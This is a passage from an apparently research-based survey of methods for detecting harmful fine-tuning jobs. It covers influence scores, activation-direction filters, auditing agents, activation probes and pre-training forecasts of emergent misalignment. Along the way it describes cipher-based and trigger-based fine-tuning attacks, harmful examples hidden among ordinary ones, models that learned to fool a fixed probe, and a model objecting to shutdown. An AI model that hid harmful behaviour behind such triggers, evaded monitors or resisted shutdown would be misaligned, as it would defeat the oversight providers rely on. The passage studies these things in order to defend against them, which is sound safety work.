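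Removing some of the examples made the model worse, with the rate rising to almost 55%, even though every example in the file was bad advice. The milder examples may weaken the effect of the stronger ones. One of the most influential examples is advice to an aspiring copywriter to skip all courses and rely on a spellchecker. One of the least influential is a recommendation of a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience who asked for an advanced one. Consistent with this explanation, training on a carefully chosen 5% of the bad advice produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, higher than training on the whole file did.

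Paulo and colleagues divided the file into ten groups by influence, trained on each group separately, and found that misalignment generally rose with influence across the whole ranking. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the most influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the least influential tenth.

Part of the difference reflects how well the model learned to give bad advice at all. After training on the least influential fifth of the examples, it gave bad advice within the training topic slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the whole file. Some low-influence examples may therefore just be less effective at training the model to give bad advice, even within that topic.

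For a provider, the drop from 45% to 40% is also disappointing, because removing the most influential fifth of the examples still left a model too badly misaligned to deploy. The sensible response to a file like this one is to reject the job.

### How a worse detector can be a better filter

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more realistic file, in which half the advice was good and half was bad. WildGuard separated the two halves almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet when they removed the fifth of the examples that each method ranked highest and retrained, the models trained on the data filtered by EK-FAC were slightly less misaligned, even though WildGuard had removed more bad advice.

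Both results can be true because AUC depends only on how often harmful examples rank above harmless ones, not on how the harmful ones are ordered. Suppose a file has five harmless examples and five harmful ones, which add 10, 8, 3, 2 and 1 points of misalignment. A detector that ranks all the harmful examples above the harmless ones, but puts the least damaging first, has an AUC of 1, yet removing its top two examples takes away only 3 of the 24 points. Another detector that puts the two most damaging examples first and mixes the other three with harmless ones might have an AUC of only 0.84, but removing its top two takes away 18 points.

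The advantage depends on removing only part of the bad advice. If half of a file is bad, removing a fifth of the file leaves at least three-fifths of the bad advice, so it matters which examples are removed. A provider with a detector as accurate as WildGuard could delete the whole bad half, and the ranking within that half would no longer matter. In the toy file, deleting the first detector's top five examples removes all the harm.

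Influence scores are therefore most useful when the provider can't delete everything harmful, or when it wants to understand what the model learned from. Here the scores only partly explained what the model learned from. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness, overconfidence and potential for harm. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate, and filtering by these ratings changed the model's behaviour less than filtering by influence did.

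### Replacing the answer with a concept

An influence score depends on which answer the provider traces back to the training data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that a particular answer represents a trait poorly, because the answer's gradient reflects everything in its text. In one case, a misaligned model gave advice about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. The researchers grouped the training examples by the features active in another model's activations. Standard influence functions gave high ranks to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. If anything, these topics had more to do with the answer's incidental details than with its violence.

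Their alternative traces a direction in activation space that represents the trait. Such directions come from earlier work by Runjin Chen and colleagues on persona vectors, which are directions associated with character traits such as evil or sycophancy. If a is the model's activations at one layer and v is the direction, the strength of the trait is v·a. Let c be the gradient of that strength with respect to the weights, measured on a test answer. With the sign set so that a high score means that the example strengthens the trait,

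Concept Influence = −c·H⁻¹g.

With this score, the highest-ranked groups for the revenge answer concerned oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

#### From Concept Influence to the projection difference

Chen and colleagues had already proposed a simpler score, the projection difference, for predicting which training data would strengthen a trait. Kowal and colleagues derive it from their own score through a series of approximations.

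1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, as before. The score becomes −c·g.
2. Rewrite both gradients in terms of activations. Let d be the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to its activations. Let J and J′ be the matrices that describe how each weight affects the activations on the training example and on the test answer. By the chain rule, g = Jᵀd and c = J′ᵀv, so the score is −v·(J′Jᵀ)d.
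3. Replace J′Jᵀ with the identity matrix too. The score becomes −v·d, which no longer involves the test answer.
4. Training pushes the activations in the direction −d. Assume that this points from the activations for the answer the model would have given, y′, towards those for the answer in the customer's file, y. If x is the user's message, the result is the projection difference:

v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

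The third step removes the most. J′Jᵀ describes how a change that training makes on one input carries over to another, and replacing it with the identity matrix assumes that the change carries over unaltered, whatever the two inputs are. That is a reasonable guess only when the two inputs are similar. The fourth step is even less rigorous, since it rests on a plausible argument about where the gradient points, without a bound on the error.

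A further shortcut, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer and scores each example by v·a(x, y). It is faster because the model doesn't have to generate an answer. However, it can give a high score to an answer the model would have generated anyway, and training on that answer would change the model little.

Kowal and colleagues timed the four methods on 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Main work for each example | Time |
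|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Compute a gradient | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Compute a gradient | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Generate the model's own answer and compare activations | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | Read the activations on the customer's answer | 57 seconds |

At these rates, a file of 50,000 examples would take about 16 hours with influence functions, two hours with the projection difference and 48 minutes with the vector filter. The actual gap is wider because the times for the two gradient methods exclude approximating the inverse Hessian. The shortcuts also need only the original model, whereas Kowal and colleagues took the test answers for both gradient methods from a model that had already finished fine-tuning.

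#### Where the shortcuts fail

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed, to measure how much accuracy the shortcuts lose. The flawed halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to GSM8K maths problems. The researchers then filtered the data, retrained, and used a judge model to score how "evil" the new model's answers were.

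Concept Influence beat standard influence functions on all four datasets. The shortcuts did well on opinions and medical advice, where the flawed examples are openly harmful and so resemble the trait. They did much worse on the maths problems, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong answer to a maths problem doesn't look evil, even if training on it makes a model slightly more evil. The assumption behind the third step should fail in cases like this.

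The best method also varied with the trait. When the researchers measured sycophancy instead of evil, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. They suggest that comparing each example with the model's own answer helped because the model was already somewhat sycophantic.

### A direction for compliance

The same idea applies to weakened refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested the gradient score on Alpaca and Dolly and found that many attacks still succeeded. They designed their own method, DataShield, around a "compliance direction". To compute it, they take 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal, and average the activations over each response's tokens. The direction is the mean for the harmful answers minus the mean for the refusals.

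They measure it at the layer that best separates compliance from refusal. To find that layer, they calculate how much of the variation along the direction at each layer is between the two groups and how much is within them. The best layer was the 14th for two Llama models and the 19th for Qwen2.5-7B.

An example's score is the projection of the customer's answer onto this direction minus the projection of the model's own answer, which is the projection difference with compliance in place of evil. DataShield avoids generating the model's answer by using the activation at the last token of the prompt instead. Across a range of datasets, the resulting scores correlated at above 0.9 with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the answers were. Those datasets included deliberate refusals, so the correlation mainly shows that the score distinguishes compliance from refusal. The retraining results are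 better evidence of how well the score ranks ordinary helpful answers, which is a harder task.

When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the highest scores, the model's attack success rate on one set of harmful requests reached 84.8%. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 with the lowest scores gave 3.3%, below the original model's 11.0%. With He and colleagues' gradient score, the figures were 75.8% and 31.5%, so the improvement was larger for finding safe examples.

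This also made DataShield a better filter. In the earlier test, which removed a fifth of each dataset, it brought the attack success rate down to 32.5% with Alpaca and 47.0% with Dolly, compared with 52.0% and 71.5% for the gradient score. Scoring 10,000 examples for a similar model took half an hour with DataShield and three and a half hours with the gradient score. The models trained on filtered data were still far less safe than the original model.

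Zhang and colleagues think that gradients are too noisy, and that He and colleagues miss signals later in an answer by using only the first ten tokens. But the highest-scoring Dolly answers were also much longer than the lowest-scoring ones, and more of them came from brainstorming and open-ended questions. Without comparing answers of equal length, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from compliance and how much from length or type of task.

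### Do the scores only match wording?

Critics of influence functions say that the scores often pick out training text that merely resembles the model's answer, or fail altogether on large language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argued the second point in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, using an experiment that resembles the problem a provider faces. They mixed 20 harmful examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones from Alpaca and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on each mixture. For harmful answers, they then checked whether the training example with the highest influence was one of the 20 harmful ones.

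When half the data was harmful, the methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time for Llama-2. When only 8% was harmful, they were right at most 7.3% of the time for Llama-2, no better than picking at random, and at most 21.2% of the time for Mistral. Comparing activations found a harmful example at least 96% of the time for both models. But only 16% of the top 20 examples this method picked for Mistral were harmful, so it was still poor at finding all of them.

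This is a real failure, because fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless data alone left its attack success rate below 1%, so the harmful examples must have caused the damage. Li and colleagues' explanations are less convincing as general objections. They show that strong damping can make the inverse Hessian almost proportional to the identity matrix, which would explain why correcting for curvature helped so little, but they didn't test EK-FAC. They also point out that harmful and harmless data moved the weights equally far but had very different effects on safety. That is an argument against measuring distance alone, and an influence score also depends on direction.

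Work by researchers who favour influence functions gives some support to the criticism that the method matches words. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning; one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passages shared few words with the answer and were about wanting to survive or not to be left alone. Surface matching may therefore fade as models grow, although these are individual cases from pretraining, not fine-tuning.

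Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain feature, such as a reflexive pronoun, and trained a small language model from scratch on the rest. If this model failed a question that the full model, trained on everything, got right, the removed sentences had probably taught the answer. The researchers then checked whether influence scores for the full model identified those sentences.

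The success rate depended heavily on the property. In the largest model trained on general text, up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences for one grammatical construction contained that construction, but at most 30% of those for reflexive pronouns contained one. An ordinary keyword search found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time. Many of the influential sentences that lacked the property were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". K-FAC was the most consistent method and gradient similarity the weakest, so the curvature term mattered more here than it did for Paulo and colleagues.

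The retraining experiments on emergent misalignment show that influence scores measure more than shared wording. If they didn't, removing the top-ranked examples would have had no particular effect on behaviour, but it changed misalignment in the predicted direction. Paulo and colleagues also computed scores using only questions about the model's persona and worldview, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. These questions share few words with career advice, but the scores still predicted which examples would make the model give misaligned answers to other kinds of question.

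It may have helped that they combined hundreds of answers, whereas Li and colleagues traced one at a time, and that they contrasted misaligned answers with aligned ones. Sindlinger and colleagues found that contrasting a correct sentence with an incorrect one was essential for two of their four grammatical properties.

Rare harmful examples remain a problem. Half the examples were harmful in the mixed files that Paulo and colleagues and Kowal and colleagues made, and Li and colleagues also found that influence functions worked at that proportion. It is harder to find 20 harmful examples that a customer has hidden among thousands. The closest test of this used OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Kowal and colleagues found that training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training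 on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. This is encouraging for the vector filter, which takes the least compute of the methods, but the harm was small to begin with, and keeping only 5% of a customer's file would rarely be acceptable.

Scoring examples one at a time also misses interactions between them. Two examples might be harmless separately but harmful together, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't show this. The scores work best on the model that produced them, so a provider would have to recompute them for each base model. Finally, tracing misbehaviour with an influence function requires harmful answers to start from, and a provider whose tests have not found the misbehaviour has none.

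## The case for judging the data and the finished model instead

Influence estimates need a harmful answer to trace, and *GradShield* computes gradients only after the finished model has failed a safety test. Both methods therefore depend on good behavioural tests. On the opposing view, a provider should work on those tests and read the customer's data instead of studying training statistics.

Gradients and weight drift are proxies for behaviour that a test can measure directly, and researchers judge them by how well they predict a finished model's answers. They also need more calibration, because a provider has to set a drift threshold for each base model and training method but can put the same questions to any model. When a provider blocks a job, it can show the customer the training examples and answers behind the decision, which are easier to discuss than a danger projection that rose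 above 6.

A warning during training may also point to temporary damage. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small chat models with LoRA on five harmless datasets. Safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and then improved. After five epochs, the two largest models were about as safe as at the start, apart from some runs discussed below. A provider that stopped such runs at the first warning would have blocked models it could have released.

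### An agent that investigates the job

The hardest jobs to catch defeat simple versions of both checks. Each example in the file looks harmless by itself, and the finished model refuses harmful requests unless the customer asks in a particular way. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, therefore gave the work to an auditing agent, a language model that investigates a job using software tools. Their agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could do four things:

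- read examples from the customer's file, or ask a smaller model to go through the whole file and copy out anything suspicious;
- send the same message to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers;
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the same set that Qi and colleagues used, either unchanged or rewritten to match a pattern in the customer's file;
- write and run Python code, mainly to encode and decode messages.

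The agent chose which tools to use and in what order, then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. Comparing the two models showed it which faults the customer's training had introduced.

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones, all run through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Two of the harmful jobs taught the model to drop its refusals when it saw a certain system prompt. Two taught it to answer harmful requests in a secret code. Two trained it on insecure code, in one case tied to a trigger phrase. One hid ten bad examples among 990 ordinary ones, and the last used number sequences written by a misaligned model. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of these files. In the file with the ten hidden examples, it flagged only ordinary ones.

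The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits, 20 per job for each set of tools. The table shows how often the agent flagged the harmful jobs with the threshold set to allow either no false alarms or a 1% false-alarm rate.

| What the agent could do | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the unchanged benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Question the two models | 0% | 1.4% | 0.563 |
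| Read the file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Read the file and question the models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus the rewritten benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus whole-file summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

The headline result, 56.2% detection in the last row, is fragile. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm, and allowing none cuts detection to 6.2%. The result in the row above is more robust, at 45.3% detection with no false alarms. All the false-alarm rates also come from the same five harmless jobs, which can't represent the variety of jobs honest customers submit.

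The agent's results depended heavily on reading the file. Without it, the agent had no basis for choosing its prompts, and the harmful models mostly looked safe. Reading the file let it form a hypothesis and test it. In one audit, it worked out a letter-substitution code from three examples and sent both models a harmful request in that code. The original model could not interpret the request, but the fine-tuned one answered it.

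The agent also recognised the fine-tuning job that taught a completely obedient persona. It correctly described the data's purpose, then confirmed it by questioning the models. Both content filters in the *GradShield* experiments handled this kind of data badly, so part of the advantage that gradients showed there may come from comparing them with weak filters.

With all its tools, the agent caught every harmful job at least some of the time. It did worst on the number sequences, where the file contains almost nothing for a reader to notice. When it did flag that file, it was often because the instruction to reply only with numbers looked like an attempt to get around refusals. The agent also struggled with a code that hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, because decoding it meant keeping track of word order over long passages. It usually missed the ten hidden examples when it looked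 at individual lines, but found them using whole-file summaries.

A signal from inside the run could add the most on jobs like the number sequences, because training on them changes the model even though the text shows no sign of it. But Egler and colleagues did not run a gradient or drift monitor on the same jobs, so their experiment can't show whether one would have caught what the agent missed.

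Some of the agent's false alarms were arguably correct. One of the harmless jobs trained a model on Kashmiri text, and that model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. Fine-tuning on Alpaca can also weaken refusals, as earlier experiments showed. The more thoroughly the agent could question a model, the more of these weaknesses it found, which helps explain why adding tools did not always improve the AUC. Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong enough auditor can get a harmless model to misbehave.

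An audit that used only the file and the two models took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning itself. When an eleventh audit reviewed the reports of ten others and investigated further, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. That would still cost only about a tenth as much as the training. The result also depends on the auditor's ability. OpenAI's o3 and the open model Qwen 2.5 72B were both worse than Claude Sonnet 4 at drawing out the harmful behaviour, and newer models would probably make better auditors.

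Even so, the agent missed harmful jobs in nearly half of its audits at its best setting. Egler and colleagues suggest tools for examining the models' internals, among other improvements, which implies that they don't regard behavioural evidence as sufficient.

### Reading the finished model's activations

One such tool is an activation probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether a request or answer is harmful. Despite the name, it is unrelated to the held-back examples used to measure probe loss. A provider can run it on the finished model whenever a customer sends a request, without having recorded anything during training.

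Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested activation probes on CIFR, a benchmark for detecting fine-tuning jobs that teach a model to answer harmful requests in a secret code. It contains seven such jobs, six harmless ones on subjects such as general conversation and proteins, and 57 small harmless ones based on the MMLU knowledge test. The base model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

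They trained a single linear probe on activations from eight fine-tuned models, four harmful and four harmless. They tested it on codes that were not in its training data and compared it with three other monitors. The table shows the share of harmful requests each detected.

| Monitor | New key for a known letter-substitution code | New code hidden in ordinary text | New family of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
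| Activation probe | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Separate Claude model | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned model judging the request itself | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

The probe also correctly classified at least 99.6% of the harmless requests in every test set. Its advantage over the Claude model came from codes hidden in ordinary text. On another code of that kind, which the probe had seen in training, the Claude model detected only 45.8% of harmful requests, although it was instructed to watch for coded messages.

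The result for the new family is less impressive than it sounds, because that code works by substitution, as did three of the four codes in the probe's training data. A more serious problem is that every coded request in the benchmark was harmful, so a probe that had only learned to recognise coded text would have scored just as well. The training results are consistent with this. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new codes, and adding a single family of codes improved it dramatically. Few honest customers write in code, so a provider might be happy to block all of it, but such a probe would be of little use against harmful jobs in plain language.

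*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives stronger evidence that harmfulness stays readable after fine-tuning. The researchers trained models by rewarding activations that a probe classed as harmless. Models trained against a fixed probe learned to satisfy it and kept giving harmful answers, while those trained against a probe that was updated throughout training became much less harmful. A new linear probe, fitted after training, still distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, about the same as the 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models.

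This test is harsher than most fine-tuning jobs would be, because an ordinary job doesn't train against the provider's probe. Cao and colleagues' classifier needed no refitting after ordinary fine-tuning. Still, the fixed probe's failure is a reason to refit the classifier on each fine-tuned model. Refitting took 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers in these experiments.

Linear probes worked on both original models, although one was a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed and the other was a Mistral model with no built-in safeguards. As with Cao and colleagues' models, the activations could show that a request was harmful even when the model didn't refuse it. An activation probe can therefore help a provider block harmful requests to a deployed model, but it can't replace a test of the model's behaviour.

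### How safety tests go wrong

A provider still needs to test the finished model after reading the data carefully, because the same data can affect two models very differently. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned several models on the same kinds of harmless data and averaged their refusal rates over seven benchmarks. Training on program code cut Llama-3.2-3B's rate from 78.1% to 13.6% but lowered Qwen3-4B's by only 0.3 percentage points.

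The most obvious weakness of the tests is that they detect only the behaviour they cover. In one of Seth and colleagues' case studies, a model trained on 1,035 loan decisions still refused 87.5% of general harmful requests, down from 91.5%. A provider that ran only this general test would have missed that, on prompts that pushed the model to break fair-lending rules, the share of answers that cited attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

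Seth and colleagues also report that refusals on the lending prompts collapsed from 8.3% to zero, but the original model had hardly refused any. All the lending percentages are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that the test had only 24 prompts and that refusals fell from two to none.

Whether a model passes a safety test can depend on the benchmark. After training on medical data, one Llama-3.1-8B model refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, two widely used sets. Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined 1,840 questions from four sources and found that training Llama-3.1-8B on the GSM8K maths problems made it look clearly safer than the original model on one set and less safe on another.

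The choice of judge also matters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Llama Guard to decide whether answers were harmful and a second model to decide whether they complied with the request. These judgments can differ because a model can answer a dangerous question safely without refusing. As Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, it gave harmful answers less often but complied more often. A provider could have reported that the model was becoming safer or less safe, depending on which judge it used.

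#### When the model is broken

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to answer at all, which can make a safety test overstate or understate how unsafe the model is. Two of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' datasets, ARC and BoolQ, train a model to reply with a single letter or a word such as "True". Some of the models then answered the safety questions the same way. Llama Guard classed many of these replies as unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone do harm.

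This probably explains much of the apparent danger in two of their results. After training on ARC, the most accurate version of Qwen3-4B gave "harmful" answers to 48.7% of the safety questions, up from 27.0%, and the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. A provider relying on these figures might block a model that had only become good at multiple-choice questions.

A broken model can also look safe. In the experiments that trained models against activation probes, the models whose harmfulness scores fell most almost never refused outright. They often changed the subject, and a large share of the Mistral model's answers to harmful requests were garbled. Its general abilities were mostly intact, because the researchers had selected versions that kept at least 95% of their original scores on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions. A provider would have had to read the answers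 to see what had happened.

In other cases, an ability test is enough to reveal the damage. One method that Seth and colleagues used to restore refusals reduced a model's GSM8K score to zero, which a refusal test alone would not have shown.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of a model's answers alongside their safety. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and high values can expose incoherent answers. For models trained on multiple-choice questions, they suggest rewriting the safety questions in that format. They also see the instability of behavioural tests as a reason to develop measures of safety based on a model's internals. Such measures would still need checking against behaviour, so they too would benefit from better behavioural tests.

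### What providers say they check

The public documentation from OpenAI and Microsoft follows the outcome-based approach. Neither OpenAI's fine-tuning guide nor Microsoft's page on safety evaluation mentions losses, gradients or weight drift as a safety check. When a job fails, both companies tell the customer which categories of harm were responsible.

Microsoft does let customers watch reinforcement fine-tuning more closely. In this kind of training, a grader scores the model's answers and training favours those with high scores. A Microsoft announcement describes a feature that shows customers sample answers and their grades at each checkpoint, so they can catch problems such as a badly chosen grader before wasting time and money. The announcement presents the feature as a debugging tool, but it also shows that a provider can inspect a model's behaviour partway through a run without using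 gradients.

The companies may do more than they publish. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention scanning training data, but in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that the company had rejected training files as unsafe without explaining why. OpenAI could also be using training statistics without saying so, perhaps to avoid helping attackers.

Customers have also found the published tests inconsistent. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had passed OpenAI's safety tests later failed them with the same settings and random seed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem, but did not say what had caused it.

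According to Microsoft's page, customers can't change the safety thresholds, and the service stores only its final verdict on whether the model is deployable. Those verdicts alone would be a poor basis for calibrating a loss or gradient monitor. To calibrate one well, Microsoft would need to run its own trial jobs or start keeping the training measurements and detailed test results from customers' jobs.

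## Is the warning visible before the damage is done?

A provider can turn down a dangerous job before training only if the customer's file, or a measurement of the original model on that file, shows the danger. A signal that appears only in the trained model comes after the provider has paid for the run. It can then only help the provider investigate, but this can still protect the public because the provider decides whether to deploy the model.

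*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons to want the warning early. If a provider repairs a model after each failed test, the repairs may overfit to the tests. And when AI systems run their own fine-tuning experiments, there may be nobody to catch a misaligned model afterwards.

### Insecure code before and after training

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients reveal emergent misalignment in advance. They used two models, built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral Small 24B, that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming, and Claude 5 Opus picked out the clearly misaligned answers.

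They then took 6,000 insecure programming examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They used SimpleLoRIF to score each example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of the harmful answers. They measured how well this score separated insecure code from secure code, using AUC, both in the misaligned models and in the same models before the insecure-code training.

| Model | AUC before training | AUC after training |
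|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |

After training, Mistral's gradients showed a clear positive link between the insecure code and harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Before training, the link was slightly negative. In Qwen, the link was weak both before and after training.

A provider screening a new file would probably get worse results than those in the "before" column, because the test compared the training examples with harmful outputs of the trained model, which don't exist until the run is over. Mistral's original gradients failed even when those outputs were available.

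The 0.865 may also overstate the link. The misaligned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, and that familiarity alone could have changed the gradients. Scoring insecure code that the models had never seen would show how much familiarity matters.

The failure before training may be partly due to SimpleLoRIF's design, which uses only the last four blocks of the network and has no refusal term or other contrast with harmless answers in its score. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. In untouched Qwen2.5-Coder models, the AUC rose from 0.507 with 0.5 billion weights to 0.590 with 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 with 32 billion.

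### Forecasting from the text

The obvious alternative before a run is to read the data, and Chen, Lee and colleagues tested how well this works. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will significantly increase a fault such as sycophancy or deception. They determined the correct answers by fine-tuning the models and then giving them 200 multiple-choice questions for each fault.

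Leading language models did badly when simply asked for a forecast, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Models asked to predict how training would affect them did worse than chance.

A more structured method reached 0.801. A language model first investigates the dataset and writes a report on its harmful patterns. It then rates how coherently the data pushes towards each of the 16 faults. A simple statistical model combines four numbers:

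- the rating for the fault in question;
- the highest rating for any fault, as a measure of how broadly the data might corrupt the model;
- how often that fault appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- how often the original model already shows it.

The second number accounted for most of the statistical model's predictive power, which fits the idea that emergent misalignment is a broad change in character. Chen and colleagues fitted the statistical model on 12 weaker models, then tested whether it generalised to five stronger ones and to new datasets.

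This result is not directly comparable with the gradient test, because the forecaster ranks combinations of model, dataset and fault, while SimpleLoRIF ranks individual examples. Some of the forecaster's success also comes from knowing which faults are common. Still, the result shows that text can give an early warning of emergent misalignment if the reader considers what the data would teach, not just whether it looks harmful.

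The forecasts are less useful for cleaning up a training file. When Chen and colleagues removed flagged examples from UltraChat, a public set of conversations, models trained on the remaining data usually gave fewer misaligned multiple-choice answers, but in open-ended conversations they behaved about the same as models trained on the full set.

### Why weakened refusals may be easier to predict

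The gradient filters that worked from original models, SafeTulu's and *GradShield*'s, were used to protect refusals, which Reddy and colleagues suggest is an easier target than emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment requires a connection between narrow training data and harmful behaviour in a different domain, and they think that connection depends more on the particular model and its stage of training.

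The suggestion is plausible. The original model can already refuse or comply with a request, and a gradient can show which of the two a training example makes more likely. Before it trains on insecure code, a model may have no comparable link between setting a careless file permission and giving advice on robbing a bank. But the experiments also used different data, models and tests of success, so they don't show that the type of harm is the cause.

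SQSD, the score based on danger and safety directions, at first looks like another success from an original model. In fact, Wang and colleagues computed the danger part of the score at late checkpoints of pilot fine-tuning runs. They looked for checkpoints where safety was falling fastest for each unit of drift:

sensitivity = change in safety score ÷ change in danger projection.

If the safety score falls by 0.6 while the projection grows by 0.2, the sensitivity is −3. The chosen checkpoints came from steps 4,050 to 6,150 of runs that lasted about 6,250 steps. This range follows from the two-phase decline described earlier.

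The choice of checkpoint had a large effect. When Dolly was scored at the sensitive checkpoint, the 1,000 examples ranked most dangerous gave Qwen3-8B an attack success rate of 71.3%. When it was scored at a checkpoint with low sensitivity, the top 1,000 gave 38.4%. The second ranking was still somewhat useful, since its lowest-ranked group gave only 1.1%, but it was much worse at finding the most damaging examples.

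With LoRA, this score may not work well when computed on the original model. The update in SQSD is B·ΔA + ΔB·A, and LoRA normally starts with B at zero, so the first term vanishes.

In eight of their 12 main tests, Wang and colleagues scored the same dataset they had used for the pilot run. A provider that did this with a customer's file would have trained on the file before scoring it. In the other four tests, they scored Alpaca using a checkpoint from a run on Dolly, and the highest-ranked group still gave attack success rates 30 to 48 percentage points above the lowest-ranked group. A provider could therefore do one pilot run on public data for each base model, then score customers' files before training on them.

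The provider would have a harder time choosing the checkpoint than the researchers did. In three of the 12 tests, the researchers passed over the most sensitive checkpoint because its scores did not predict the damage consistently. They knew this because they had trained models on the ranked groups. Doing the same for a live job would defeat the purpose of screening it.

### Borrowing scores from another model

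A provider could save time by scoring a file once with a small model and reusing the scores for every model it offers. SafeTulu worked this way, and scores from Qwen3-0.6B helped models from three families.

SQSD scores also transferred between models. Wang and colleagues ranked examples with one model and trained another on groups of 1,000 of them. In every case, the attack success rate fell steadily from the highest-ranked group to the lowest.

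| Source of the scores | Model trained | Data | Highest group | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 42.6% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 79.6% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Dolly | 55.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Dolly | 28.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B with LoRA | Qwen3-8B, all weights | Dolly | 10.7% | 2.6% |

Qwen's scores worked better for finding examples that were dangerous for Llama than for finding safe ones. With Llama's own scores, the highest-scoring group gave almost the same result as with Qwen's, 79.8%, but the lowest-scoring group gave only 4.7%. A provider that used Qwen's scores to choose a safe subset for Llama would have been badly misled.

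Transfer was less reliable for emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues swapped the two sets of harmful answers, so that each misaligned model computed gradients on the other's answers. Mistral's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.865 to 0.832, but Qwen's fell from 0.604 to 0.247. With Qwen, secure code therefore scored higher than insecure code in about three out of four comparisons, and a filter that deleted the highest-scoring examples would have removed mostly secure code.

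The model that computes the gradients seems to matter more than the source of the answers, since Mistral did well with either set of answers and Qwen did well with neither. In the original models, the swapped answers gave AUCs of 0.502 and 0.535, close to chance.

Paulo and colleagues also found that influence scores work best on the model that produced them. On the bad car advice, rankings from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and on the career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from repeated runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so chance differences between runs don't explain the disagreement between models.

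Retraining confirmed the difference. When OLMo's data was filtered using other models' scores, removing the most influential examples instead of the least usually made less difference than it did with OLMo's own scores. Using scores from a model in the same family did not clearly help.

These scores also come too late for screening, because computing them requires answers from an already misaligned model. It would be risky for a provider to compute them once on a small model and reuse them on larger ones, because they transfer weakly.

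### How a run can bend towards danger

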